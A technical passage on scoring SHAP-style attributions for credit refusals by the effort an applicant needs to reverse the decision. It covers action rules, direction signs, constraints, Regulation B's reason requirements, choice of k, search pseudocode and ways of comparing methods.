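Here $Q_i$ is the quantile of feature $i$, and $s_i$ is +1 if the person should raise the feature and −1 if they should lower it. The number $d_i$ is the relative effort that they put into it, and $\lambda$ is how far they go. For a feature outside the top $k$, or with an attribution of zero or less, $d_i = 0$. For the others,

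$$d_i = \phi_i \ \text{ (proportional)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad d_i = r_i \ \text{ (random)},$$

where $r_i$ is a random positive weight. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, the person moves away from their current position along a straight half-line in quantile space.

With $k = 2$, the applicant's CF-SHAP list gives income an attribution of 0.10 and utilisation 0.04, so under the proportional rule income moves 2.5 percentiles for every percentile of utilisation. Each unit of $\lambda$ lowers the risk score by 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.066. The gap is 0.12, so the applicant is approved at $\lambda$ = 0.12/0.066 = 1.82, after earning £9,091 more and using 7.3 percentage points less of their card limit, at an L1 cost of 0.255. The comparison with the population gives utilisation 0.12 and income 0.10. If the applicant follows that list instead, they earn £6,122 more and use 14.7 points less, at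 a cost of 0.269.

Only the ratios between attributions matter here. Multiplying every attribution by ten gives the same half-line, and $\lambda$ just shrinks to compensate.

Dividing effort among features in proportion to their attributions isn't the best approach, even in a linear model. In such a model, an attribution is the feature's weight times the person's distance from the background mean, so a person who follows the proportions puts extra effort into features on which they are far behind. The division that requires the least total effort depends only on the weights, under both L1 and L2. An applicant who follows the population list would put more effort into utilisation than into income, although a one-percentile improvement in income would help this applicant more than the same improvement in utilisation.

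The random rule suits a letter that lists reasons without numbers. Suppose the share of effort the applicant puts into income is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, with the rest going to utilisation. Their L1 cost then lies between 0.24 and 0.30 and averages 0.268 for both lists, because both have the same two features at the top. So under this rule an attribution can score well by picking good features and directions, but it gets no credit for good proportions. With $k = 1$, the two rules are identical. Both rules are assumptions rather than findings about what applicants do.

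### Why a line and not a region

The person is confined to a line, although the listed features span a whole region of possible changes, because the score assumes the person finds the easiest successful change, and a region gives them too much to search. An applicant who considers every combination of a higher income and a lower utilisation, in steps of one percentile, has 71 × 81 = 5,751 options, including no change.

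The search is much easier on a half-line. Quantile-shift costs grow with $\lambda$, so the first approved point the person reaches has the lowest cost of any approved point on it. They can keep going in the same direction, reapply from time to time and stop when the lender approves them, without knowing the model or even the cost function. With the CF-SHAP list and steps of one percentile of income, this applicant would succeed at the nineteenth step.

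Nineteen applications is still a lot to ask, and people who take larger steps can miss the smallest change that would get them approved. If the person with 99% utilisation cuts five points at a time, they go from 69% to 64%, missing the approval range between 65.1% and 67.7%. They are first approved at 49%, after a cut of 50 points, when a little over 31 would have been enough. An analyst who computes the score by checking evenly spaced values of $\lambda$ can make the same mistake.

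### Which way each feature should move

The half-line formula needs a direction for each feature. CF-SHAP uses the direction sign $\tau_i$, which points from the person's own value towards the mean of their counterfactuals. Albini and colleagues argue for calculating $\tau_i$ separately for each person, because two people with the same top feature may need to change it in opposite directions.

Suppose a second lender looks only at card utilisation $u$ and treats both heavy and very light use as risky. Its risk score is $f(u) = |u - 0.3| - 0.1$, and it approves anyone between 20% and 40%. It refuses one applicant at 5% and another at 80%. If the background is the people it approves, spread evenly over that range, the attributions for utilisation are 0.20 and 0.45, so utilisation counts against both applicants. The approved people average 30%, so the sign is +1 for the first applicant, who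 raises utilisation, and −1 for the second, who lowers it. Both changes move the applicant towards approval.

Most attribution methods don't provide signs showing which way to change a feature. To include these methods in the comparison, Albini and colleagues use the sign of the correlation between the feature and the adverse label across the dataset, so everyone gets the same sign for a given feature. In an evenly spread population, utilisation has a correlation of about 0.35 with refusal by the second lender, because it refuses more people above its preferred range than below it. Since the correlation is positive, everyone is told to lower their utilisation. This works for the applicant at 80%, but the applicant at 5% cuts their utilisation to zero, is still refused, and receives a score of minus infinity.

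If CF-SHAP uses signs specific to each person and its competitors use global signs, CF-SHAP may do better because it ranks the features better or because its signs are better. An analyst can separate these effects by also scoring every method with the same signs.

Individual signs are always right in a linear model, at least for the features the person changes. If $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is positive, then $w_i$ and $x_i - \mu_i$ have the same sign, so moving from $x_i$ towards $\mu_i$ lowers the risk score. In a non-linear model, the signs can be misleading, because the average of several counterfactuals isn't necessarily in the direction of the nearest one. Suppose someone has a utilisation of 30%, and half of their counterfactuals are at 20% and half at 60%. The mean is 40%, so the sign is +1. Following the sign, the person raises their utilisation by 30 points, when cutting it by 10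 points would have been enough.

### The minus sign in the printed formula

There is also a trap for anyone who implements the rule from the 2022 paper. The printed formulas subtract the signed step:

$$Q_i(x'_i) = Q_i(x_i) - \lambda\, \tau_i\, d_i.$$

With the global sign, this is correct. The adverse label is 1, so a positive correlation means that high values go with refusal, and the person should move down. The individual sign already points in the direction the person should go, and subtracting it sends them the other way. The applicant's three features show the conflict:

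| Feature | Individual sign | Global sign | Helpful move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1 | −1 | Up |
| Card utilisation | −1 | +1 | Down |
| Account age | +1 | −1 | Up |

If the applicant changes their income, the top feature in the CF-SHAP list, the formula as printed lowers it from £30,000 towards £15,000. Their risk score rises from 0.12 to 0.27, they never get the loan, and the attribution scores minus infinity.

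The README of the released package, *Counterfactual SHAP* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022), doesn't include a sign convention, and neither does the README of the separate repository for the experiment scripts. The published results probably weren't produced with reversed signs, since those would have moved people away from approval and CF-SHAP would have performed very poorly.

The safest approach is to store the direction of the helpful move, $s_i$ in the half-line formula above, and always add the step. Then $s_i$ equals the individual sign or the negative of the global sign. A small linear model is a good test. For this applicant, with $k = 1$ and the CF-SHAP list, the code should return an L1 cost of 0.24.

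### Changes that nobody can make

None of these rules excludes impossible changes. A half-line can end at an applicant who is three years younger, has 1.7 late payments, or owns 40% of a home and rents the other 60%. Cheon and colleagues collect the constraints that would exclude such points, with examples from lending:

| Constraint | Example | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable feature | Age | The person can't act on it |
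| One-way change | Record of a recent payment | It can only increase |
| Whole numbers | Late payments | The new value is a whole number from 0 to 12 |
| Valid category | Housing, stored as separate columns for own, rent and other | Exactly one column equals 1 |
| Logical link | Savings account and savings balance | Without an account, the balance is 0 |
| Causal link | Years of account history and age | Age rises along with account history |

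Most of these are awkward to handle with a half-line. Housing is perhaps the worst, because an attribution gives each of its three columns a separate number. The "rent" column can be in the top $k$ when "own" is not, even though a person who leaves one category has to enter another. The analyst therefore has to treat the columns as one feature, for example by adding up their attributions. Features that take only whole numbers have to be rounded. Rounding several of them moves the point off the line, so the analyst has to check the decision again at the rounded point.

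Cheon and colleagues start from the constraints instead of a line. They write a changed input as

$$x' = x + v + z(v),$$

where $v$ is what the person does and $z(v)$ is what follows from it in the other features. In their method, $v$ changes one feature at a time. The reachable set $R_j(x)$ contains every point that the person can get to by acting on feature $j$ within the constraints. (They reserve the term "action set" for the changes $v + z(v)$, so it is their reachable set that corresponds to the action set in counterfactual-ability.) The causal link in the table shows why the formula has two parts. Nobody can act on their age, so $v$ is always zero for it, but keeping an account open for longer makes $z(v)$ positive.

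In one of their examples, a refused borrower is 24 years old and has three loans and no guarantor. By changing only the number of loans, the borrower can get down to two, one or none, and the model would approve them with two or none but not with one. Adding only a guarantor gives one reachable point, where the model approves them. The borrower can't change their age, so the reachable set for age is empty.

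For features with few possible values, a program can list every feasible change. For each new value, it finds the smallest combined change that satisfies every constraint, records it, excludes it and searches again until none remain. For other features, the program draws random changes and keeps the feasible ones. In one experiment, Cheon and colleagues drew 500 points for each feature. If 1% of the feasible changes would succeed, a sample of that size has less than a 1% chance of missing all of them.

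Sampling is less suitable for counterfactual-ability, which depends on the easiest successful change rather than on the share of changes that succeed. A sample can't underestimate the effort that change requires and will usually overestimate it. It is better to list every point where possible, or to use an optimiser to search for the easiest successful change.

### Limits that differ between people

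The constraints in the table apply to everyone, but individuals also have their own limits, which can greatly shrink the action set. Budde and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applicants with four features that people can in principle change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Their most thorough method used complete information about how the features affect one another and accepted only realistic profiles. It found a successful change for 96% of applicants when all four features were available, 80% with three, 54% with two and 22% with one.

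Part of that drop comes from requiring realistic profiles. A faster method that encouraged realism without requiring it still succeeded for 84% of applicants with one feature available, but only 26% of its suggested profiles met the realism standard. Budde and colleagues chose the available features at random because they had no data on what real applicants can change. The percentages may be quite different for real people, who might well be unable to change the same one or two features. It still seems likely that an attribution can score well under constraints that apply to everyone and be useless to many real applicants.

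Time is another limit. Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, argues that a change's feasibility can depend heavily on timing, because actions take time to produce their effects. If the loan applicant needs the money within a year, their account can get only one year older, which lowers the risk score by 0.01 of the 0.12 they need. But the account ages without any effort, so if a raise takes a year to arrive, it needs to be £11,000 instead of £12,000.

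### Knock-on effects

The action rules in the 2022 paper always set $z(v)$ to zero, so the scores can misstate how large a change the person has to make.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, use a simple linear version of these effects. If the vector $a$ lists how much the person acts on each feature, the features change by

$$\Delta x = G_x^\top a.$$

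Each entry of the matrix $G_x$ is the total change in one feature, along every causal path, when the person directly changes another feature by one unit. If no feature affects any other, $G_x$ is the identity matrix, and the only features that change are the ones the person changes directly.

Suppose the loan applicant would use part of a raise to pay down their card, so that raising income by one percentile lowers utilisation by 0.3 percentiles. A raise of $s$ then lowers the risk score by 0.5$s$ + 0.4 × 0.3$s$ = 0.62$s$. They need a raise of £9,677 ($s$ = 0.194) instead of £12,000, and their utilisation falls by 5.8 percentiles without any separate effort.

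An analyst who adds knock-on effects to the action rule should use a cost function that covers only the action $v$. The cost then falls from 0.24 to 0.194. If the function instead adds up the changes in all the features, the cost rises to 0.252, so a side effect that makes things easier for the applicant appears to make them harder.

It can be hard to tell whether a change belongs in $v$ or in $z(v)$. Budde and colleagues point out that one person might be able to raise their savings directly, by selling possessions, while another can do it only by earning more. Savings would then be in only the first person's action set, even though both could end up with the same balance.

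Another causal question is whether a change makes the person a better borrower. Avasarala and colleagues distinguish improvements in someone's ability to repay from changes that affect only the model's output, such as opening dummy card accounts to raise a credit score. Similarly, if our applicant owes £4,000 on a card with a £5,000 limit, raising the limit to £8,000 cuts their utilisation from 80% to 50%, and they get the loan without repaying any of the debt. Counterfactual-ability treats this the same as paying down the debt. If many people did it, the lender would have reason to retrain its model, and the same advice might stop working. An analyst can exclude such changes from the action set only if the data distinguish them from repayment, which a utilisation rate alone doesn't do.

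### Choosing between the rules

The action rule changes how the applicant's two lists compare. The table gives L1 quantile-shift costs when the applicant uses the top two features, without knock-on effects. The last row also applies the earlier 10% limit on a raise, which caps the applicant's income at £33,000.

| Action rule | CF-SHAP list | Population list |
|---|---|---|
| Half-line, proportional effort | 0.255 | 0.269 |
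| Half-line, random effort (average) | 0.268 | 0.268 |
| Free choice within the top two | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Free choice, income at most £33,000 | 0.285 | 0.285 |

Only the proportional half-line distinguishes the lists. The others depend on which features are in the top two, not on their order or size, so they can't distinguish lists with the same members and signs.

A half-line suits a person who receives only an attribution. The proportional version makes sense if they see the numbers, or bars of different lengths, and the random version makes sense if they see only feature names. Free choice within the top $k$ makes more sense if someone can search on the person's behalf, such as an adviser with access to the model, or if the lender offers a calculator for trying out changes. Otherwise it is best to treat free choice as a bound on what the person can achieve, because nobody who changes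 only the listed features in the listed directions can do better.

Either rule should include constraints if the scores are meant to apply to real applicants. A full reachable set is particularly useful for data with many categories and counts, where most points on a straight line describe people who couldn't exist. But reachable sets for single features leave out anyone who has to change two features at once, so the analyst may need to allow joint changes too.

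Combining constraints with a half-line also requires deciding what the applicant does on reaching a limit. Here they reach their income limit of £33,000 before getting the loan. If they stop there, both lists score minus infinity. If they hold income at the limit and keep cutting utilisation, they succeed at a cost of 0.285 with either list, the same as under free choice. Continuing seems closer to what a determined applicant would do, but it assumes that they recognise the limit and carry on with the rest of the list.

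It is worth computing both the half-line and free choice under the same constraints where possible, because the difference in cost is what the person loses by not knowing how to divide their effort. Without the cap on income, the difference is 0.015 for the CF-SHAP list and 0.029 for the population list under proportional effort. Both are small compared with the 0.24 that the applicant needs anyway.

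## How the number of listed features changes the score

With one listed feature, the score is 0.24 when the applicant acts on the CF-SHAP list and 0.30 when they act on the population list (lower is better). With two, the gap shrinks to 0.015 if the applicant divides their effort in proportion to the attributions, and it disappears if they choose freely. The number of listed features, $k$, therefore affects both the score and how well it separates the lists.

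### How many reasons a refusal letter contains

For US credit, the refusal letter largely determines $k$. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to reasons. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, lenders must give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just tell an applicant that their score was too low. It can leave the reasons out of its first letter, but it must then tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them.

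The regulation doesn't fix the number of reasons. According to the official commentary, listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but a lender that uses credit scoring must include every factor that was a principal reason, so four is a convention and not a legal maximum. Albini and colleagues justify their top-$k$ assumption by saying that regulations require companto provide only the most important features, which is slightly stronger than the US text.

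The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* follow the same convention. The one for credit scoring gives four reasons: insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report. Another sample is a checklist with 23 possible reasons and a space for others.

A lender that relied on a credit score must also give the applicant a second list, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. This list names up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if the number of inquiries is one of them. The factors explain the credit score, which is only one input to the lender's decision, so disclosing them doesn't satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal. An analyst scoring an attribution of the lender's own model should count only the reasons for the refusal.

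The lender also doesn't have to explain in the letter how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. Such a letter contains no magnitudes, which rules out the proportional action rule, and it may also omit the direction of each factor's effect.

Recent changes to Regulation B haven't affected any of this. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises two final rules from 2026. The April rule ended liability for practices that have unequal effects without discriminatory intent, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. The NCLC, a US consumer law organisation, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that a pending lawsuit seeks to overturn it. The May rule removed reasons for denial from the data that lenders must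 report on small-business loans, which is separate from what they tell applicants. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from July 21, 2026, still contains the remark about four reasons. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on refusal notices and complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation and remains in force.

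### With free choice, a longer list never costs more

Suppose first that the person can make any combination of changes to the listed features, as long as each change is in the direction of its sign. Let $T_k$ be the set of the top $k$ features, leaving out any whose attribution isn't positive. The action set is

$$A_k = \{x' : x'_i = x_i \text{ if } i \notin T_k, \quad s_i\,[Q_i(x'_i) - Q_i(x_i)] \ge 0 \text{ if } i \in T_k\},$$

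where $s_i$ is the direction of the helpful move, as before.

Take any point in $A_k$. It leaves the next feature on the list unchanged, and leaving a listed feature unchanged is always allowed, so the same point is also in $A_{k+1}$. Each action set therefore contains the one before it:

$$A_1 \subseteq A_2 \subseteq A_3 \subseteq \dots$$

Now let $C_k$ be the lowest cost of any point in $A_k$ that reverses the decision, or infinity if no point does. Every successful point in $A_k$ is still available in $A_{k+1}$, at the same cost and with the same decision. The minimum over the larger set can't be higher, so

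$$C_{k+1} \le C_k.$$

The proof doesn't depend on the form of the model or the cost function, so it covers tree ensembles as well as linear models. It also holds when there are limits on what the person can change, provided the limits are the same for every $k$. But it requires the order of the list and the direction signs to stay fixed as the list gets longer, so the analyst has to break ties the same way every time.

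With the population list, the loan applicant's L1 cost falls from 0.30 to 0.24 when income is added to utilisation, because they can then raise their income alone. Adding account age has no effect. The CF-SHAP list puts income first, so the cost is 0.24 for every $k$. Under L2, which makes small changes to several features relatively easy, the cost with the CF-SHAP list keeps falling as features are added, from 0.240 to 0.187 to 0.179.

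A longer list also makes the search much harder. If feature values change in steps of one percentile, adding a third feature to the CF-SHAP list raises the number of options from 5,751 to 465,831. The best option under L1 is still one of the 71 that change only income.

### On a half-line, it can

An applicant who follows a fixed direction can't ignore a listed feature. With $k = 1$ and the CF-SHAP list, they raise only their income. With $k = 2$, every step also changes their utilisation. The two half-lines meet only at the applicant's current position, so neither contains the other and the proof doesn't apply.

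In a linear model, it is easy to work out when an extra feature raises the cost. With the same symbols as before ($g$ for the gap, $w_i$ for the weights and $d_i$ for the relative effort), the L1 cost of moving every listed feature the right way, without reaching a limit, is

$$C = g\,\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i |w_i|\,d_i} = \frac{g}{\bar w},$$

where $\bar w$ is the average size of the weights, with each feature counted according to its share of the effort. An extra feature raises the cost if its weight is below the average of the features already on the list, and lowers it if its weight is above.

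The table shows the L1 quantile-shift cost for the loan applicant. "Equal effort" means moving every listed feature by the same number of percentiles. It is a simple stand-in for the random rule when the person sees only the features' names.

| Action rule | List | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free choice | CF-SHAP | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| Free choice | Population | 0.300 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
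| Equal effort | CF-SHAP | 0.240 | 0.267 | 0.327 |
| Equal effort | Population | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.327 |
| Proportional effort | CF-SHAP | 0.240 | 0.255 | 0.265 |
| Proportional effort | Population | 0.300 | 0.269 | 0.305 |

With equal effort and $k = 3$, shifting every feature by $s$ lowers the risk score by (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2)$s$ = 1.1$s$. The applicant needs $s$ = 0.12/1.1 = 0.109, and the three shifts total 0.327. This means earning £5,455 more, using 10.9 points less of their card limit, and waiting a little over two years.

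With $k = 2$, the required shifts were 0.133 in income and 0.133 in utilisation. Adding account age reduces each of these by 0.024, or 0.048 in total, but waiting for the account to age adds a shift of 0.109. Putting the same effort into income or utilisation would have lowered the risk score more.

For proportional effort with $k = 3$ and the population list, the attributions are 0.12 for utilisation, 0.10 for income and 0.06 for account age. One unit of $\lambda$, the distance travelled along the half-line, lowers the risk score by 0.4 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.110. The applicant needs to lower the score by 0.12, so $\lambda$ = 0.12/0.110 = 1.091 and the cost is 1.091 × (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.06) = 0.305.

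The values in the last row fall and then rise. Utilisation has a weight of 0.4, so adding income, at 0.5, raises the average weight to 0.445 and makes the change easier. Adding account age, at 0.2, lowers the average to 0.393, so an applicant who acts on the whole population list needs slightly more effort than one who stops after the first entry. CF-SHAP gives account age only a fifteenth of the total attribution, so adding it increases the effort much less.

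Under L1, then, the ideal list for this applicant has one entry. This fits poorly with one argument for attributions, that they leave the person some choice. A half-line gives the person no choice about which listed features to change. Someone who would find it hard to earn more may be glad to see utilisation on the list, but under the half-line rules they have to change both income and utilisation.

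### What short and long lists test

With $k = 1$, the score depends only on which feature comes first and on its direction sign, so a near-tie counts as much as a clear lead. The unlucky background sample described earlier moved income to the top of the population list. With $k = 1$, that swap changes the cost from 0.30 to 0.24, which eliminates the difference between the two lists. With $k = 2$ and proportional effort, it changes the cost only from 0.269 to 0.266. A larger $k$ doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a near-tie between the last listed feature and the first unlisted one can still cause a jump.

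As $k$ grows, the lists start to contain the same features. In the table this happens at $k = 2$, and from then on only proportional effort distinguishes the lists. They overlap at such a small $k$ because the model has only three features, but it could take a much larger $k$ in a realistic model. Albini and colleagues test values of $k$ from 1 to 5 on models with 11, 20 and 23 features, where two lists of four can easily differ.

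With $k = 3$ and proportional effort, CF-SHAP leads by 0.265 to 0.305. But which attribution sizes do well depends on the cost function. L1 rewards an attribution for concentrating on the feature with the largest weight, and CF-SHAP gives two-thirds of its total to income. L2 rewards an attribution for matching the proportions of the weights, and here the population list comes closer. Under L2, the costs with proportional effort are:

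| List | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CF-SHAP | 0.240 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Population | 0.300 | 0.191 | 0.183 |

The population list is now slightly better for $k = 2$ and $k = 3$, and adding features lowers the cost for both lists. For this applicant, which list scores better depends on both $k$ and the norm. An analyst could therefore determine which list scores better by choosing $k$ after seeing these results.

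Longer lists also test more direction signs, but only if the person has to follow them. Suppose the CF-SHAP list gave the wrong sign for utilisation, so that following it meant using more of the card limit. The error makes no difference with $k = 1$, because the applicant sees only income, or with $k = 2$ and free choice, because they can leave utilisation alone and get the loan at a cost of 0.24. With $k = 2$ and equal effort, the increase in utilisation cancels most of the benefit of the extra income. The applicant reaches 100% utilisation after 20 percentiles, when their risk score has fallen by only 0.02. The attribution scores minus infinity if they stop there, but if they keep raising their income, they eventually get the loan at a cost of 0.60. Free choice can therefore hide a sign error that would matter a great deal to someone who followed the whole list.

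### When one change isn't enough

Some decisions can't be reversed through any single feature. Imagine a lender that approves only people who earn at least £40,000 and also use no more than 50% of their card limit. In quantiles, both limits are at 0.5, and we can write the risk score as

$$f = \max\bigl(0.5 - q(\text{income}),\; q(\text{utilisation}) - 0.5\bigr),$$

with refusal above 0. The applicant, who earns £30,000 and uses 80% of their limit, scores max(0.20, 0.30) = 0.30. If they raise their income to £65,000, the top of the range, their score stays at 0.30 because of their utilisation. If they pay off the card completely, it falls only to 0.20 because of their income. With $k = 1$ there is no solution, and every possible attribution scores minus infinity.

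With $k = 2$ and free choice, the applicant needs £10,000 more income and a 30-point cut in utilisation, which costs 0.50. Equal effort costs 0.60, because the applicant keeps raising their income until utilisation has fallen far enough and ends up earning £5,000 more than necessary. For proportional effort, suppose the background is one accepted person exactly at both limits. The Shapley values are then 0.20 for utilisation and 0.10 for income. The applicant has cut utilisation by 40 points by the time their income reaches £40,000, and the cost is again 0.60.

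Cheon and colleagues' responsiveness score considers one feature at a time. It is the share of permitted changes to that feature that produce the favourable decision. If every feature scores zero, either the person cannot reverse the decision or they have to change at least two features together. In the second case, Cheon and colleagues suggest adding a warning to the explanation not to assume that the features work independently.

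They also list a feature only if changing it alone could reverse the decision, so the person can pick any entry. The features in a refusal letter based on Shapley values don't necessarily meet this condition, but applicants may well assume they do. If our original applicant picks one listed feature at random and changes only that, the average L1 cost with the CF-SHAP list is 0.24 for one feature, 0.27 for two and 0.38 for three. With the population list, it is 0.30, 0.27 and 0.38. Here again, a longer list can raise the L1 cost, this time because the applicant has more chances to choose a poor option.

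A personal limit can make a second feature necessary even when the model doesn't require one. With the original lender, an applicant who can't earn more than £33,000 can't reverse the decision by changing income alone. The CF-SHAP list then scores minus infinity with $k = 1$, while the population list still gives a cost of 0.30 because it starts with utilisation. With $k = 2$ and free choice, both lists give a cost of 0.285. Without the income limit, the CF-SHAP list scored better at $k = 1$ only because the applicant could raise their income by £12,000.

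### Setting k and reporting the curve

The main result should use the number of reasons the person will see. If a lender's letters list four reasons, the analyst should use $k = 4$, even if another value separates the attributions more clearly. If the number of reasons varies between letters, the analyst can use each person's own number. The analyst should make this choice before comparing methods.

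The analyst should combine features into the reasons that applicants see before taking the top $k$, because one reason can cover several columns of data. The CFPB's sample checklist, for example, includes "Excessive obligations in relation to income" as one reason, although a model might have separate features for debts and income. Several columns for housing status could likewise become one line in a letter. The action rule also has to allow a change to any feature behind a listed reason.

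The results should also include the rest of the curve, from $k = 1$ up to at least the length of the longest letter. Under free choice, the point where the curve stops falling shows how many features the person needs to see. Under equal or proportional effort, a rise shows that the list has started to include features that aren't worth the effort. As $k$ goes from 2 to 3, the difference between proportional effort and free choice for our applicant grows from 0.015 to 0.025 with the CF-SHAP list and from 0.029 to 0.065 with the population list. A lender that sees such a rise could try a shorter letter, but only if it keeps every principal reason. Regulation B requires the lender to disclose these reasons even if the applicant would gain little or nothing by acting on them.

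## Computing the score and comparing methods

Once an analyst has chosen the cost function, the action rule and $k$, a program can score an attribution by search. It starts from the refused person's values, moves along the half-line that the attribution determines, and runs the model at each point until the model approves. To compare two attribution methods, the analyst runs this search with both methods for the same people and compares the costs.

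### The search

1. Run the model on test data that played no part in its training, and keep everyone who gets an adverse decision.
2. Compute each person's attribution and direction signs with every method.
3. Take the $k$ largest positive attributions and set the relative effort $d_i$ for each of those features. This fixes the half-line.
4. Move along the half-line in small steps. At each step, convert the quantiles back into feature values and run the model on them.
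5. At the first approval, record the cost and the changed inputs. If every listed feature reaches its limit without an approval, record an infinite cost.

The threshold in the first step determines who is in the sample and how far their scores must move. In their 2023 follow-up paper, Albini and colleagues set it so that the model's share of positive predictions on the training data equals the true share of positives. If the lender in the loan example raised its threshold from 0 to 0.02, the applicant's gap would shrink from 0.12 to 0.10, and the raise from £12,000 to £10,000.

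In the pseudocode below, `s[i]` is +1 if raising feature `i` helps and −1 if lowering it helps, and `h` is the step size.

```
INDUCED_COST(x, phi, s, effort, k, h):
    T = the k features with the largest phi[i],
        keeping only those with phi[i] > 0 and s[i] not 0
    if T is empty: return infinity
    for i in T:
        d[i] = phi[i]       (proportional rule)
            or effort[i]    (random rule)
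    divide every d[i] by the largest d[i]
    for i in T:
        room[i] = 1 - Q_i(x[i]) if s[i] = +1, else Q_i(x[i])
    lam_max = the largest room[i] / d[i]
    for lam = h, 2h, 3h, ..., lam_max:
        x_new = copy of x
        for i in T:
            q = Q_i(x[i]) + lam * s[i] * d[i], cut off at 0 and 1
            x_new[i] = value of feature i at quantile q
        if F(x_new) = 0: return c(x, x_new)
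    return infinity

for each person x in the test data with F(x) = 1:
    effort = one random positive number per feature
    for each method M:
        phi, s = attribution and helpful directions from M
        cost[M, x] = INDUCED_COST(x, phi, s, effort, k, h)
```

*Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (White and d'Avila Garcez, 2019) uses a one-feature version of this search. The method moves one feature away from the person's value in regular steps, within a range of possible values, while holding the other features constant.

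With the CF-SHAP list, $k = 2$, proportional effort and steps of one percentile of income, the loan applicant succeeds at step 19, as before. The program records a cost of 0.266, although the exact cost is 0.255.

An error of that size can change the result of a comparison. With steps of five percentiles, the measured cost is 0.280 for the CF-SHAP list and 0.275 for the population list. The true costs are 0.255 and 0.269, so the order is reversed. Bisection fixes this. Once a step ends in approval, the program tests the midpoint between that point and the previous one, keeps the half that contains the change of decision, and repeats. Ten repetitions make the interval about a thousand times shorter.

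Floating-point rounding can also change the measured cost when a point lies exactly on the threshold. The applicant's score should be exactly 0 after a raise of 24 percentiles, but rounding can leave it slightly above 0. A program that uses one-percentile steps without bisection then reports a cost of 0.25 instead of 0.24.

### Where a simple search goes wrong

Bisection is safe only inside the last step. Cheon and colleagues' model, for example, would approve the borrower using 99% of their credit at a utilisation between 65.1% and 67.7% or below 50.4%. A program that bisects the whole range from 99% to 0% first tests 49.5%, which the model approves, and then looks for the boundary between 49.5% and 99%. The model refuses at the next three midpoints (74.3%, 61.9% and 55.7%), so the program settles on 50.4% and reports a cut of 48.6 points, although 31.3 would have been enough. Small steps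 from the starting point avoid this error if no step is wider than the narrowest stretch of approvals, but the analyst usually doesn't know that width.

For tree models, the program doesn't need to guess a step size. A decision tree compares features with fixed cut-offs, so its output can change only when a feature crosses one. The same is true of an ensemble of trees, though it has more cut-offs. The program can therefore list all the cut-offs for the top $k$ features, calculate how far along the half-line the person crosses each one, and run the model just after each crossing. If four listed features have 100 cut-offs each, this takes at most 400 runs and can't miss a stretch of approvals, however narrow.

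Cut-offs also explain why the definition of counterfactual-ability uses "arg inf" rather than a minimum. A model that approves only people with a utilisation strictly below 50% approves someone at 49%, 49.9% and 49.99%, and each of these changes has a lower cost than the one before, so no approved point has the lowest cost. In practice, the lender records the feature in some smallest unit, so a lowest-cost approved value does exist.

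Quantiles stop at 0 and 1, so a feature can reach its limit before the person gets approved. The pseudocode holds that feature at the limit and keeps moving the others. The program therefore has to calculate the cost from the actual change in each feature, not from the distance along the line. In the earlier example with a wrong sign for utilisation, the applicant raised utilisation by 20 percentiles, hit the limit, and continued until their income had risen by 40. The cost was 0.60. Multiplying the distance of 0.40 by two features would give 0.80, which includes 20 percentiles of change in utilisation that didn't happen.

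Features that take only whole numbers cause a similar problem. Suppose again that 80% of people have no missed payments, 15% have one and 5% have two, so the quantiles are 0.80, 0.95 and 1. Someone with two missed payments who moves down to 0.88 falls between one and none. Rounding back towards the starting value seems most sensible, and gives them one missed payment and a cost of 0.05, not 0.12.

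A common rule for converting a quantile $q$ back to a feature value takes the smallest value whose quantile is at least $q$. This rounds towards the starting value when a person lowers a feature but away from it when they raise one. If the number of guarantors had the same distribution as missed payments, someone with no guarantor would gain one by moving up a tenth of a percentile. The program should also check that the conversion never moves a feature in the wrong direction. For example, a test applicant who earns more than anyone in the training data has an income quantile of 1, and converting that back to pounds would lower their income to the highest in the training data.

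### People with no solution

Averaging the costs does not give a useful summary if even one person has no solution, because that person's infinite cost makes the average infinite.

Leaving out the failures makes the average finite but can favour a method that fails on hard cases. The results of Ahmed and colleagues for a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, show how large the effect could be. The method of Wachter and colleagues reversed 37 of 50 decisions (74%) at a mean distance of 0.070, while CoGS reversed all 50 at 0.216. These averages cover only the successes, as the figures for another method show. It succeeded for 29 of the 50 people and changed 1.034 features on average, which is 30 changes divided by 29 people. The CoGS average therefore includes 13 people who are missing from the average for Wachter and colleagues' method. If those 13 had a mean distance of 0.63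 under CoGS, both methods would have the same mean distance for the remaining 37.

An analyst could instead assign each failure a large finite cost, but the value chosen can determine which method has the lower average cost. Suppose method A has a cost of 0.25 for 98% of people and fails for the rest, while method B has a cost of 0.29 for everyone. A has the lower average if a failure counts as 1, but B does if it counts as 3. The averages are equal at 2.25, and it is hard to justify choosing a value on either side of that.

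### Wins minus losses

The 2022 paper compares methods person by person instead. With $c_{A,j}$ and $c_{B,j}$ for person $j$'s costs under methods A and B, the measure is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[c_{A,j} < c_{B,j}] - \mathbb{1}[c_{A,j} > c_{B,j}]\Bigr),$$

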